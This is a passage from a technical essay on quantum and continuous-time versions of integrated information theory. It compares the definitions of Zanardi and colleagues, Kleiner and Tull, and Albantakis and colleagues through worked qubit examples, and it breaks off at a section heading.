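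Zanardi and colleagues describe each step of a network's evolution by a completely positive map that conserves total probability and leaves complete noise unchanged. The second condition is a simplifying assumption that makes the reversed map T† a legitimate process too, so the cause repertoires need no normalising.

### From repertoires to Φ

The repertoires of a mechanism M over a purview P follow the recipe that Tull and Kleiner later applied to any process theory:

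eff(M, P) = Tr_P′ T(ρ_M ⊗ ω_M′), caus(M, P) = Tr_P′ T†(ρ_M ⊗ ω_M′).

Here ρ_M is M's present state, M′ and P′ are the units outside M and P, and Tr means discarding. Each formula calculates a whole repertoire at once. Version 3.0 multiplies separate repertoires for single units, but Zanardi and colleagues drop that step, along with conditional independence, because entanglement is essential to quantum theory.

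They measure distances with the *trace distance*,

D(ρ, σ) = ½‖ρ − σ‖₁,

which is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of ρ − σ. It equals the largest difference in probability that any measurement could reveal between the two states, and so it never exceeds 1. A pure qubit lies 1/2 from noise. The definitions of φ and the core purview are the same as in version 3.0.

The new device is a way of storing all the concepts in one matrix, the *conceptual structure operator*:

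C(T) = ½ Σ φ(M) |M, α⟩⟨M, α| ⊗ ρ_α(M).

The sum runs over every mechanism M and over α = cause and α = effect, and ρ_α(M) is the repertoire over the core purview, with noise added for the remaining units. The labels |M, α⟩ give each repertoire a block of its own, so the matrix is a filing cabinet with two drawers for every mechanism. The distance between an intact network and a cut one is the trace distance between their operators, which works out as

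¼ Σ ‖φ(M)ρ_α(M) − φ_z(M)ρ_α,z(M)‖₁,

where the subscript z marks values after the cut. The integrated information Φ is the smallest such distance over all ways of cutting the network in two. If a cut destroys a concept, φ_z(M) is zero, both drawers are empty, and the concept contributes φ(M)/2 whatever its repertoires looked like. The quantum theory therefore needs no null concept.

The cut is the symmetric one. It replaces T with T₁ ⊗ T₂, in which each part evolves separately with noise in place of the other.

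### Two qubits that swap

The simplest interesting network is the quantum version of the two-bit copying loop. Its two qubits, A and B, swap states at every step. Suppose A is in state |1⟩ and B is in |0⟩.

The concepts match those of the classical loop. A fixes B's past and future state at |1⟩, which is a distance of 1/2 from noise, so A has a φ of 1/2. B has the same φ with A as its purview, and the pair has a φ of zero.

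There is only one way to cut two qubits apart. After the cut, each qubit's next state depends only on noise that used to be the other qubit, so both concepts disappear. Each contributes half of its φ, and

Φ = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 1/2.

The quantum value is 1/2 because a symmetric cut destroys both concepts entirely and the factor of 1/2 in the operator halves the total. This value is the same for every pair of pure, unentangled states, including superpositions. Kleiner and Tull's formula also gave 1/2 for the classical loop, but because a one-way cut destroyed half of each concept.

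### A partial swap

The first effect with no classical counterpart appears when the qubits only partly exchange states. Zanardi and colleagues start both qubits in the same pure state and study the evolution e^{itS} = cos t + i sin t · S, where S is the swap. At t = 0 the qubits are unchanged, and at t = π/2 the swap is complete.

With c² = cos² t and s² = sin² t, A's effect on itself has a φ of c²/2, and its effect on B has a φ of s²/2. If the evolution were a coin toss between doing nothing and swapping, A's effect on the two qubits together would have a φ equal to the smaller of these values, so the joint purview would never win. But the quantum evolution is a superposition of the two alternatives, and this adds a term to the joint repertoire that neither qubit shows alone. For a swap that is less than half complete, φ over the joint purview is

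½ [ s²/2 + √(s⁴/4 + c²s²) ].

This exceeds c²/2 once c² falls below 2/3. From that point on, the core purview of each qubit is the whole pair, until c² falls below 1/3 and it becomes the other qubit. Φ jumps at both points, where cos t = √(2/3) and cos t = 1/√3. The 2018 definitions give these values:

| Stage | Core purview of each qubit | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0, no interaction | itself | 0 |
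| just before cos t = √(2/3) | itself | 11/72, about 0.15 |
| just after | both qubits | 3/8 |
| t = π/4, halfway | both qubits | about 0.57 |
| just before cos t = 1/√3 | both qubits | about 0.47 |
| just after | the other qubit | 3/8 |
| t = π/2, complete swap | the other qubit | 1/2 |

Half a swap is therefore more integrated than a whole one, partly because the pair now also has a concept, with a φ of 7/16 at t = π/4.

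Φ jumps when the algorithm switches from one purview to another, even though each φ varies smoothly with t. At cos t = √(2/3), two purviews have the same φ but different repertoires, and the definition doesn't say which to use, so Φ could be either 11/72 or 3/8. This is awkward if Φ is interpreted as an amount of consciousness. It matters less when looking for phase boundaries, where a sharp line may be useful.

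### Larger networks

In a ring of more than two units, each passing its state to the next, Φ does not depend on the number of units. If each unit has d levels (d = 2 for qubits), then every unit has a concept with a φ of 1 − 1/d. The weakest cut isolates one unit. That unit loses its cause and its effect, the unit before it loses its effect and the unit after it loses its cause, so three concepts disappear and

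Φ = (3/2)(1 − 1/d).

This is 3/4 for qubits and approaches 3/2 as the number of levels per unit grows. If the units form two or more separate rings, a cut between the rings changes nothing, so Φ is zero.

At the other extreme, Zanardi and colleagues consider an interaction that acts on all n qubits at once. Each qubit starts in |+⟩, the equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the interaction can flip it to |−⟩, the same superposition with the opposite sign. After a time t, the network is in a superposition of "no qubit has flipped" and "every qubit has flipped", with probabilities cos² t and sin² t. At t = π/4 these are equal. If we take any group of two or more qubits as the mechanism and replace the rest with noise, the qubits in the group either all flip or all stay the same, with equal probability. Splitting the group destroys this correlation, so every such group has a φ of at least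 1/2.

Any cut divides at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 groups, and each concept it destroys contributes at least 1/4, so Φ is at least (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/4. In simulations with three, four and five qubits, the best fit was log₂ Φ = 1.04n − 2.35, which makes Φ roughly a fifth of 2ⁿ. Zanardi and colleagues call a network *holistic* if Φ grows exponentially with its size. They prove that Φ cannot exceed the number of concepts, so a holistic network must have exponentially many concepts.

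The holistic phase in this example depends as much on the decision to drop conditional independence as on quantum mechanics. When part of the network is noise, the remaining qubits are correlated, like two coins that always land the same way up, but not entangled. IIT 3.0 would multiply the qubits' separate probabilities and remove the correlation, so no group of two or more would keep its concept, except perhaps the whole network. That would leave at most n + 1 concepts, and Φ could not grow exponentially.

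Most interactions in physics involve two particles at a time, and for these the paper offers only preliminary numerical results, on networks of up to seven qubits. Φ grew roughly as n^2.38 when each qubit interacted with its neighbours in a ring, and as n^2.03 when every qubit interacted with every other. Zanardi and colleagues suggest that interactions among a fixed number of units always give power-law rather than exponential growth. They may be right, but seven qubits are too few to establish this. Between three and seven qubits, the ring's power law rises by a factor of about 7.5, as would an exponential that grew by about two thirds with each added qubit. Larger simulations are computationally demanding, because seven qubits already require about 2.4 million splits of mechanisms and purviews for each evolution, and there are 63 cuts to try.

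One general result has been proved for networks with local interactions. Influence in such a network spreads at a limited speed, apart from an exponentially small remainder, and the same limit applies to φ. A mechanism therefore has almost no integrated effect on a purview that its influence has not had time to reach.

### An entangled pair that does nothing

All these examples start from unentangled states. Zanardi and colleagues warn that entangled states can give dramatically different results. In their example, a maximally entangled pair of qubits has a Φ of 3/4 even though the pair undergoes no evolution and the qubits don't interact during the period analysed.

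The number, 3/4, is easy to reproduce as a φ. If the pair's state does not change over time, its present state is also its past and future state. Each qubit alone is complete noise, so neither has a concept. The pair does have one, because every split replaces the entangled state with noise on both qubits. The entangled state has eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the noise has four eigenvalues of 1/4, so the distance between them is ½(3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 3/4.

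But this is the φ of one mechanism, and the definition of Φ does not seem to give the same value. The cut replaces T with T₁ ⊗ T₂. When T does nothing, neither do T₁ and T₂, so the cut leaves the evolution unchanged, every concept survives, and Φ = 0. To get a positive value, the cut must also break up the state, replacing the entangled pair with two separate noisy qubits. The concept then vanishes and contributes half of its φ, so Φ = 3/8. The paper has a lemma in which a cut splits every repertoire into two factors, but its proof assumes an unentangled state.

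Kleiner and Tull's general definition allows either reading, because a cut includes both a cut state and a cut evolution. If the cut changes only the evolution, Φ measures what the present connections contribute. Φ is then 0 for the idle entangled pair and 3/8 for the same pair under a swap. The swap leaves the entangled state unchanged, so the two networks have identical histories and differ only in whether a connection is present. If the cut also divides the state, Φ is 3/8 for both networks and no longer distinguishes them.

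The first reading fits IIT better, because the theory holds that a part of a system exists for the rest only if it can make a difference to it. Entanglement usually results from a past interaction, but once the qubits are apart, nothing done to one changes the density matrix of the other. Part of the difficulty remains, because the idle pair still has a concept with a φ of 3/4, and in IIT an experience consists of concepts. In *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, a later revision of the quantum measure, Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) accept integration of this kind and describe it as the constraints that a quantum state places on itself.

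The problem also arises in classical systems. In the toy theory IIT(Class), the state of two classical bits can be a probability distribution in which both are on or both are off, with equal chances. The theory gives this pair a φ of 1/2 even if the bits never interact. Version 3.0 avoids this by requiring every unit to be definitely on or definitely off. Quantum theory has no equally simple solution, because two entangled qubits can have a completely definite joint state while neither has a definite state of its own.

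Some physicists define integrated information from the state alone. *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* (Kremnizer and Ranchin, 2014) defines it as the quantum relative entropy between a system's density matrix and the product of its parts' density matrices, minimised over ways of dividing the system. This gives the entangled pair 2 bits, whatever its dynamics. It is a reasonable measure of how far a state is from being a collection of separate states, but it no longer measures causes and effects.

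### Dividing the state space differently

So far the cuts have separated one set of qubits from another. In a footnote, Zanardi and colleagues suggest minimising Φ over all *virtual* partitions as well. We can describe the four-dimensional state space of two qubits as a pair of two-level systems in a continuum of ways. The parity example was a small version of this, because two classical bits allow only three such descriptions, up to relabelling.

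The minimum over this larger set cannot exceed the ordinary Φ. Zanardi and colleagues call this a much more stringent and uniquely quantum definition of integration. It would also remove the arbitrary choice of units, at least for two-part divisions, because no set of units would be privileged.

It may be too stringent. If the two swapping qubits are both in state |1⟩, the swap leaves the joint state unchanged. We can then choose four mutually perpendicular states, including the present one, that the swap changes at most by a phase, and define two virtual qubits by labelling these states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Another footnote in the paper shows that an evolution of this form leaves such a state, and every partly noised version of it, unchanged. The virtual Φ is therefore 0, although the ordinary Φ of the swap in this state is 1/2. The same argument applies to any number of qubits whenever the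 evolution is reversible and the present state is pure and stationary.

Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, found a similar problem with a measure based on the state. Every pure state is unentangled under some description, so minimising over descriptions removes all the integration from pure states. Mixed states keep a little. The most integrated state that Tegmark found in a numerical search has three equally likely possibilities out of four. Each of its two parts has an entropy of 0.918 bits and the whole has 1.585 bits, which leaves 0.25 bits shared between them. Larger systems do worse. Since people are plainly aware of more than a quarter of a bit, Tegmark concluded that the definition needed at least one more principle. The figure does not carry over to the 2018 measure, which also depends on the dynamics, but the problem has the same cause in both cases. With enough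 freedom in drawing the boundary, one can usually find a place where little crosses it.

In Tull and Kleiner's framework, virtual partitions are just additional members of a system's decomposition set. The framework requires this set to be finite, but here it is infinite. Core purviews can switch suddenly, as in the partial swap, so there might be no weakest partition, only a sequence of partitions whose values approach a limit.

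### Two different quantum cuts

Kleiner and Tull say that quantum IIT is a special case of their general definition, and Tull and Kleiner describe the 2018 theory as "precisely" IIT(**Quant**). But the cuts in the two papers differ, and only one matches the original.

Tull and Kleiner use the product of two evolutions, T₁ ⊗ T₂, as in 2018. The formula in Kleiner and Tull puts noise into one part, D′, and runs the whole evolution once:

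T_z(ρ) = T(ρ_D ⊗ ω_D′).

The formula works like a one-way cut when D′ influences only D. For example, in a swap, replacing B with noise removes B's effect on A and leaves A's effect on B intact. But the formula also removes any influence D′ has on itself, which a cut between D and D′ should not do.

Two qubits that never interact, each staying in its own pure state, show the consequence. Each has a concept with a φ of 1/2, because its present state fixes its own past and future. The product cut changes nothing, so Φ = 0, as it should be for two separate systems. The formula in Kleiner and Tull replaces one of the qubits with noise, which removes its concept. Φ then rises to 1/4, even if we measure the change with the 2018 distance.

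The distances differ too. Kleiner and Tull multiply the distance between two repertoires by the concept's φ before the cut. The 2018 formula multiplies each repertoire by its own φ and then compares the results, so a concept that loses only its cause still counts as wholly lost. Tull and Kleiner allow either the weighted distance or a second option, in which proto-experiences are density matrices that need not have a total probability of 1. For four small networks, the table gives the Φ of the whole network under each set of definitions. The first three networks start from pure, unentangled states.

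| Definitions | Swap | Ring of three qubits | Two idle qubits | Idle entangled pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zanardi and colleagues | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tull and Kleiner, unnormalised density matrices | 1 | 3/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tull and Kleiner, weighted distance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kleiner and Tull | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/8 |

The values in the last row cannot be what anyone intended. Two independent qubits get the same Φ as two that exchange states at every step, and the idle entangled pair gets the highest value. The swap gets the published answer only because two differences cancel, so a reader who programmed that paper's quantum section as printed and tested it only on the swap would not notice anything wrong.

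If D also influences D′, the formula cannot be repaired by turning it into a proper one-way cut, in which D receives noise in place of the state of D′ while D′ keeps its influence on itself. Such a cut would use the state of D twice, once with noise to give D's own next state and once with the real state of D′ to give the next state of D′. As with the one-way cuts of version 3.0, this requires copying the state of D, which is impossible for a general quantum state.

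The claim of exact recovery therefore needs some correction, but less than the last row might suggest. With the product cut and unnormalised density matrices, the general algorithm gives exactly twice the 2018 value of Φ for every network that the 2018 theory covers. The factor of two arises because the general definition adds the cause and effect distances, whereas the conceptual structure operator takes half of each. It cannot change which cut is weakest or which of two networks is more integrated. The agreement is looser with the weighted distance, which gives the swap and the ring of three equal values, although the 2018 theory ranks the ring higher. The general algorithm then also looks for a major complex among the subsystems. Zanardi and colleagues had no reason to include this step, because they were interested in whole networks and not in which part of them might be conscious.

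## Making the quantum measure agree with the classical one

If a qubit starts in state |0⟩ or |1⟩ and passes only through gates that never create superpositions, it behaves like an ordinary bit. A quantum version of IIT should give such a system the same values as the classical theory, but the 2018 version does not. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham make this one of their main objections in *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism* (2023), where they published their revised measure. They accept Kleiner and Tull's finding that the 2018 theory has the same overall structure as IIT 3.0, but two theories with that structure can still assign different values to the same system.

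The agreement matters because IIT places consciousness at whichever grain of description has the most integrated information. To apply this rule to a neuron, we would have to compare its classical and quantum descriptions, and the comparison means little if the two measures use different scales. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) give this as their motive in *Reply to Rourk*, which answers a comment proposing that the brain might use partly quantum mechanisms. They take no position on whether it does.

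They aim to match version 4.0 of the classical theory, but they translate only its φ for a single mechanism and leave the Φ of a whole system for later.

### A correlation from a shared input

The COPY-XOR gate has two input bits, A and B, and two outputs. C copies A, and D is the XOR of A and B. The quantum CNOT gate does the same to qubits in the states |0⟩ and |1⟩. If A is on and B is off, both outputs are on.

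To find the effect of B alone, we replace A with noise. A is then on half the time, and both outputs are on exactly when A is. Each output is random, but the two always match. Splitting them destroys the match, so in the 2018 theory B has a φ of 1/2 over the pair, as much as A has over C. Version 4.0 gives B an effect of zero because it feeds C and D separate noise in place of A.

Albantakis and colleagues say that the correlation comes from A, the input C and D share, and that crediting it to B is a mistake. This is only partly convincing. The outputs are correlated because of A, but B determines how they are correlated. If B were on, they would always differ. B therefore affects the relation between C and D, although it affects neither of them separately. IIT disregards this effect because it treats C and D as separate physical units, an assumption deliberately dropped in the 2018 theory.

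The extra correlation is easy to overlook. *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory* (Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti, 2018), a version of the same paper, averages the distance between repertoire and noise over all 16 combinations of mechanism and purview. It reports 11/64 for a CNOT gate with both qubits in |1⟩, but its definition gives 13/64. The missing 1/32 is the contribution of B's effect on the pair.

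### Keeping entangled qubits together

The classical remedy is to compute a repertoire for each unit of the purview and multiply them. Applied to qubits, this would also destroy entanglement, and a maximally entangled pair would turn into noise. Albantakis and colleagues therefore multiply only where there is no entanglement to lose:

1. Compute the effect repertoire as in 2018 and call it ρ.
2. Find the finest division of the purview into blocks for which ρ is a mixture of pure states, each of them a product across those blocks.
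3. Take the state of each block by itself and multiply: eff(M, P) = ρ₁ ⊗ … ⊗ ρᵣ.

For B in the CNOT gate, ρ is an even mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩. Neither state is entangled, so C and D are separate blocks. Each is noise, so their product is noise and φ is zero, as in the classical case. A maximally entangled pair forms a single block, so the rule leaves it unchanged, as it does every pure state. A mechanism that completely determines its purview therefore loses nothing.

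For causes, the rule divides the mechanism instead of the purview. It finds the unentangled blocks of the mechanism's present state, runs each one backwards using T†, with noise elsewhere, then multiplies the resulting matrices and normalises the product. If all the matrices are diagonal, the rule multiplies the probabilities state by state, as version 3.0 does.

The two rules differ because IIT assumes units are independent of one another given the past, but not given the future. If D is on now, A and B must have differed, and the rule for causes keeps that correlation. D therefore has a cause over the two inputs with a φ of 1/2, although B has no effect on the two outputs. A CNOT gate undoes itself when applied twice, so the 2018 theory treats these two cases alike, whereas the 2023 measure distinguishes past from future even when the evolution is reversible.

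The rule for causes has a gap, because matrices can give different products in different orders. Take the half-completed swap from the 2018 paper, and suppose that the first qubit is now in |0⟩ and the second is in the equal superposition |+⟩. If the purview is the first qubit, the two matrices to multiply, written row by row, are

(3/4, 0; 0, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/4; 1/4, 1/2).

Their product has 3/16 in one off-diagonal corner and 1/16 in the other. In a density matrix these entries must be complex conjugates, so the product is not a quantum state, and multiplying in the other order only swaps them. The problem cannot arise when the evolution is reversible and the purview is the whole system, or in the examples that Albantakis and colleagues work out for CNOT with pure inputs. A general definition would need another way to combine the matrices.

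### The quantum intrinsic difference

The 2018 theory uses trace distance to compare repertoires. Albantakis and colleagues object that trace distance measures what an experimenter could detect, whereas IIT is concerned with what a mechanism specifies from within the system. They instead use a quantum version of the intrinsic difference from IIT 4.0.

Let ρ have eigenvalues pᵢ and eigenvectors |i⟩, and let σ have eigenvalues qⱼ and eigenvectors |j⟩. The *quantum intrinsic difference* is

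QID(ρ‖σ) = maxᵢ pᵢ ( log₂ pᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂ qⱼ ), with Pᵢⱼ = |⟨i|j⟩|².

The number Pᵢⱼ measures how far an eigenvector of one matrix overlaps with an eigenvector of the other. If ρ and σ commute, meaning that ρσ = σρ, we can choose the same eigenvectors for both. Then Pᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, the sum reduces to log₂ qᵢ, and

QID(ρ‖σ) = maxᵢ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is the classical intrinsic difference. Density matrices that represent ordinary probability distributions are diagonal and always commute, so the two measures agree on them.

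When the matrices do not commute, the difference depends on how their eigenvectors overlap. Let ρ be the pure state |+⟩ and let σ be diagonal with entries 3/4 and 1/4. Each eigenvector of σ has an overlap of 1/2 with |+⟩, so the difference is −½ log₂(3/4) − ½ log₂(1/4), or about 1.21 ibits.

The mechanism specifies as its effect the eigenvector that gives the maximum when σ is noise. To find φ, the measure keeps that eigenvector fixed and replaces σ with the repertoire after a split. The measure also has a different scale from the trace distance. Fixing n qubits completely gives n ibits relative to noise, whereas the trace distance approaches 1 as n grows.

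### Results for two and three qubits

The next table shows the effects of a CNOT gate's input, in ibits.

| Input (A, B) | Output (C, D) | Single qubits with an effect | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | A: 1 | 1 |
| −, + | −, + | B: 1 | 1 |
| +, 0 | maximally entangled | none | 2 |
| 0, + | 0, + | A: 1 and B: 1 | 0 |

The first row matches version 4.0's result for the COPY-XOR gate. A alone determines C, so the pair adds only information about D. The pair's effect on D alone ties with its effect on C and D together, and Albantakis and colleagues choose the larger purview in a tie.

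In the second row the qubits exchange roles. A CNOT gate flips the second qubit between |0⟩ and |1⟩ when the first is |1⟩, and it also flips the first between |+⟩ and |−⟩ when the second is |−⟩. Depending on its input, the gate therefore sends influence from A to B or from B to A, which the classical COPY-XOR gate cannot do.

The third row has no counterpart among classical circuits. The inputs completely determine the joint output but determine nothing about either output qubit alone, so their whole effect is on the two outputs jointly. In the last row, the gate leaves its input unchanged and neither qubit affects the other.

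The measure also distinguishes two kinds of entanglement among three qubits. The GHZ state is (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and the W state is (|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3. Albantakis and colleagues apply an evolution that leaves the state unchanged, so that each state constrains only itself. The GHZ state has one constraint of 3 ibits, on all three qubits together. The W state has constraints on every subset of the qubits. Each qubit is in |0⟩ with probability 2/3 rather than 1/2, which gives a φ of about 0.28 ibits, and each pair remains entangled when we ignore the third qubit.

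Part of this contrast comes from the repair. Any two qubits of the GHZ state always match, and the 2018 definitions would count that correlation. The 2023 rule discards it because the pair is not entangled.

### The trouble with mixed states

It can be hard to tell whether qubits in a mixed state are entangled. For two qubits there is an exact test, the Peres–Horodecki criterion, which involves rearranging the density matrix and checking for negative eigenvalues. In larger systems this test can miss some kinds of entanglement, and researchers are still working on methods for detecting them. The code that Albantakis and colleagues released handles reversible gates on two or three qubits.

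Even a perfect test for entanglement would leave problems in the definition, because the definition keeps either all of the correlation in a block or none of it. Suppose two idle qubits are in a mixture of a maximally entangled state, with weight p, and noise. They are entangled only if p is greater than 1/3. Just above that value, the rule keeps the whole state and φ is about 1/2 ibit. At 1/3, the rule replaces the state with noise and φ drops to zero, even though the state has hardly changed.

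There may also be no finest division into blocks. Some mixed states of three qubits are unentangled across every split into one qubit and the other two, but are not mixtures of three-qubit product states. The three divisions into two blocks then tie, and they give different repertoires. One such state is the uniform mixture over a four-dimensional subspace of the eight-dimensional state space. A reversible evolution can produce it from one qubit in a definite state and two maximally mixed qubits, so the problem can arise for a single qubit in a three-qubit network.

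### From one mechanism to a whole system

Albantakis and colleagues expect that the rest of version 4.0 can be translated too, but they identify several obstacles. One is deciding whether mixed states should count. Classical IIT evaluates only definite states, but a set of qubits entangled with its surroundings has only a mixed state. It is unclear whether such a set meets IIT's requirement that causes and effects be specific.

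Another is whether a qubit remains the same unit from one step to the next, as a neuron does. In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023, revised March 2026), McQueen, Durham and Müller describe a case where integration depends on the answer. Two photons travel through crossed optical cables whose ends feed back into their beginnings. If the units are the photons, each keeps its own polarisation and the two never interact. If the units are the polarisations at two fixed places, they swap at every step and form the familiar loop. McQueen and colleagues choose the places, because IIT favours whatever has the most integrated information. This choice is consistent, but it tends to raise integrated information, whereas Zanardi and colleagues' suggestion of minimising over all possible divisions tends to lower it.

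Measurement is harder still. The rule for effects works for any quantum evolution, including a measurement whose result is not yet known, but the rule for causes relies on T† undoing T, which happens only in reversible evolutions. After a measurement, infinitely many earlier states could have led to the result, and Albantakis and colleagues know of no way to assign them probabilities. The difficulty is choosing a rule, because different rules give different answers even when they both start from complete noise. Suppose a measurement finds a qubit in |0⟩. The Petz map with a uniform prior gives |0⟩ as the earlier state. If we instead treat all pure states as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' rule, the average earlier state has a probability of only 2/3 for |0⟩. The answer also depends on how one interprets quantum theory, since a measurement result carries almost no information about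 its cause if collapse is spontaneous, but might carry much more if hidden variables determine it.

Open systems raise a similar problem, because part of a reversible system need not evolve reversibly. Albantakis and colleagues define effects for finite-dimensional quantum evolutions in general, but their paper restricts the calculation of causes to reversible evolutions. Their reply to Rourk nevertheless describes the whole measure as applying generally.

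This restriction limits how much the agreement with classical IIT shows. Of the 256 deterministic rules for updating two bits, only 24 are reversible. The copying loop and the COPY-XOR gate are among them, but AND and OR gates are not, because they lose information about their inputs. A quantum circuit needs an extra qubit to reproduce an AND gate, and Albantakis and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot simply ignore that qubit or treat it as fixed. The quantum circuit and the classical gate therefore compute the same function with different causal structures, so there is no reason for their φ values to match.

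The classical measure for whole systems has also changed. The revised version, introduced in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025), gives deterministic systems a score of zero. Among single units that tend to repeat their state, the highest score is 0.427, for a unit that does so about 74% of the time. The φ of a single mechanism is unchanged, so the quantum and classical measures still agree for CNOT. But a direct quantum translation of the whole-system measure would give zero to every isolated system in a pure state that evolves reversibly, because its next state is certain. Mayner and colleagues suggest that the necessary indeterminism could come from the collapse of the quantum state, but the quantum measure has no rule for causes when collapse occurs.

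In later work, McQueen and colleagues use a quantum version of IIT to examine a proposal that superpositions of different experiences collapse faster the more the experiences differ. They show that a single collapse term cannot produce this effect even for the two-unit loop. Tracking every component of an experience could take 27 terms for two bits and 99 for two qubits. In their example, one unit is in |+⟩ and the other in |0⟩, which they regard as a superposition of two conscious states. The 2023 measure suggests a different reading, since it treats |+⟩ as a definite state and gives each qubit a φ of 1 ibit, as in the classical loop. McQueen and colleagues leave open what a more general IIT would imply.

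*Integrated Information in Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)* (2025) defines another quantum Φ as the smallest distance between a state and any product of the states of two parts. Like the collapse measure of Kremnizer and Ranchin, it depends only on the state, so it is zero for the copying loop in any definite classical state, however strongly the units affect each other. It therefore cannot agree with classical IIT.

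### Does the repair fit the process-theory recipe?

The repaired repertoires fit Kleiner and Tull's set-based definition, which requires only a repertoire and a replacement for each split, however they are calculated. Tull and Kleiner's recipe is stricter because it builds every effect repertoire from the same diagram, whatever state the mechanism is in. Under the 2023 rule, how the resulting state is divided depends on what that state is.

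The CNOT gate shows why no single process can do this. Suppose the mechanism is both inputs, with B in |0⟩. The repertoire is |00⟩ if A is in |0⟩ and |11⟩ if A is in |1⟩. A process would therefore have to send an even mixture of these two input states to an even mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩. But because this mixture is not entangled, the repaired rule separates the qubits and returns noise on both. Version 3.0 avoids the conflict by considering only definite states of a mechanism, but entanglement rules out that restriction in quantum theory.

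Once we know the state and its blocks, we can still draw the repertoire. We use one copy of the original diagram for each block. In each copy, we insert the mechanism's state and discard everything except that copy's block. This does not violate the no-cloning theorem, because we already know the state. The repaired repertoire is therefore a valid state in Quant, but the choice of diagram comes from outside the process theory.

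Extending the rule to other theories would require adding definitions of pure states and mixtures to the recipe's ingredients. In Class, the pure states are the definite ones, so every state is a mixture of products and every unit forms its own block. The rule then gives the classical product of single-unit repertoires. In CStar, it would separate classical bits and keep entangled qubits together, which is roughly what Tull and Kleiner hoped to do with leaks.

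Giving up the requirement that repertoires be processes is a smaller loss than one might expect. Tull and Kleiner need the requirement to split an entangled mechanism, but Albantakis and colleagues do without it by taking the state of each half by itself and calculating its repertoire from scratch.

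## Extending the definition to continuous time and continuous states

The quantum versions of IIT still move a system forward in discrete time steps. Kleiner and Tull extend classical IIT to continuous time and to continuous quantities such as voltages. They change how the repertoires are calculated and, for unbounded states, enlarge the space of proto-experiences, but leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

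The extension was a response to *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019), which sets out the problems that unbounded states and memory cause for version 3.0 of integrated information theory. Barrett and Mediano add that even where version 3.0 gives an answer, that answer depends on an arbitrary choice of distance.

### Following a trajectory

To find how far a mechanism M constrains a purview P, Kleiner and Tull proceed as follows:

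1. Fix M in its present state and put the rest of the system in some state v.
2. Follow the whole system through time and record the probabilities for P's state at each time t.
3. Repeat this for every v and average the results, giving every v the same weight.

This gives a distribution p(t) for every time t, with effects at positive times and causes at negative times, so time does not have to be discrete.

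One step ahead, the method gives the same effect repertoires as version 3.0. Cause repertoires can differ because the method averages over the other units' present states instead of their past states. In the earlier three-unit network with A on, version 3.0 gives a probability of 1/3 each to "only B was on", "only C was on" and "both were on". The new method starts from the four possible present states of B and C, and excludes the one that has no possible predecessor. If we treat the predecessors of each remaining state as equally likely, the three probabilities become 4/9, 5/18 and 5/18. Treating them as equally likely is an extra assumption, because the laws of an irreversible system don't determine its past.

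Kleiner and Tull also assume that a system's state determines its trajectory. This accounts for a neuron's memory only if the neuron's "state" includes how recently it fired. Barrett and Mediano consider averaging over all past histories instead, and describe a case where this fails. A number S goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability, and an observer records only whether S is above a threshold. S can drop to the threshold in one step only if it is just above it, and then the chance is 1/2. The probability that the record stays the same therefore depends on how S is distributed, and the range of possible values grows without limit as the history gets longer. If S is equally likely to have any of the first N values above the threshold, the probability is 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.5 for one value and 0.95 for ten. It approaches 1 as N grows, which would suggest that the record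 never changes, even though a random walk crosses every threshold repeatedly.

### Choosing a moment

The algorithm needs a single distribution for effects and another for causes, which requires choosing a time. When time is discrete, Kleiner and Tull use the neighbouring steps. For continuous time, they mention the slope of p(t) at the present moment, a fixed interval Δ, and the limits as t goes to plus and minus infinity. They consider the limits the most reasonable choice.

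The slope captures immediate influence, but it isn't a probability distribution, because its entries sum to zero and some may be negative. Its size also depends on the unit of time. If the trajectory is smooth, the slopes towards the past and the future are the same, so they can't distinguish causes from effects.

A pair of bits illustrates the problem with the limits. Suppose A and B each copy the other at random moments, once a second on average. If they differ, the first copy makes them equal, and they stay equal. The pair therefore has two stable states, both on and both off. If A is on now and B is unknown, B is eventually on with probability 3/4. Without information about A, the probability would be 1/2, so A's long-run effect on B has a φ of 1/4.

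Now suppose that errors also occur, with a fair coin toss resetting each bit about once every 100 seconds. The table gives the φ of A's effect on B at different times.

| Time ahead | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1 second | 0.216 | 0.214 |
| 10 seconds | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| 100 seconds | 0.250 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 seconds | 0.250 | 0.00001 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0 |

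The errors hardly matter during the first second, but they reduce φ to zero in the limit, and would do so even if they occurred once in a million years. Any finite system that changes at random moments and can get from every state to every other eventually settles into one distribution, wherever it started. Knowing a mechanism's present state then makes no difference to the limiting distribution, so every φ is zero. Only differences that last forever affect the limit. The state of a brain's matter in the distant future presumably doesn't depend on which neurons are firing now, so a living brain would probably have no concepts by this measure.

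Periodic systems have a different problem. In the original copying loop, if A is on now, B is certain to be on after every odd number of steps and has a probability of 1/2 of being on after every even number. These probabilities keep alternating, so they have no limit. Averaging over time would give B a probability of 3/4 of being on, but A's average is also 3/4, so this would not distinguish A's effect on B from its effect on itself.

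A computer's clock signal is periodic too, so an ideal clocked machine has no limit while it runs. If the machine halts and its clock stops, the limit exists but depends on what the program leaves in memory. If random errors can eventually take the machine from any state to any other, and also disturb the timing of its clock, the limit exists and every φ is zero. Rewiring would not change the result for the ideal running machine or the one with errors, although IIT's conclusions about computers are supposed to depend on the wiring.

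### A finite interval

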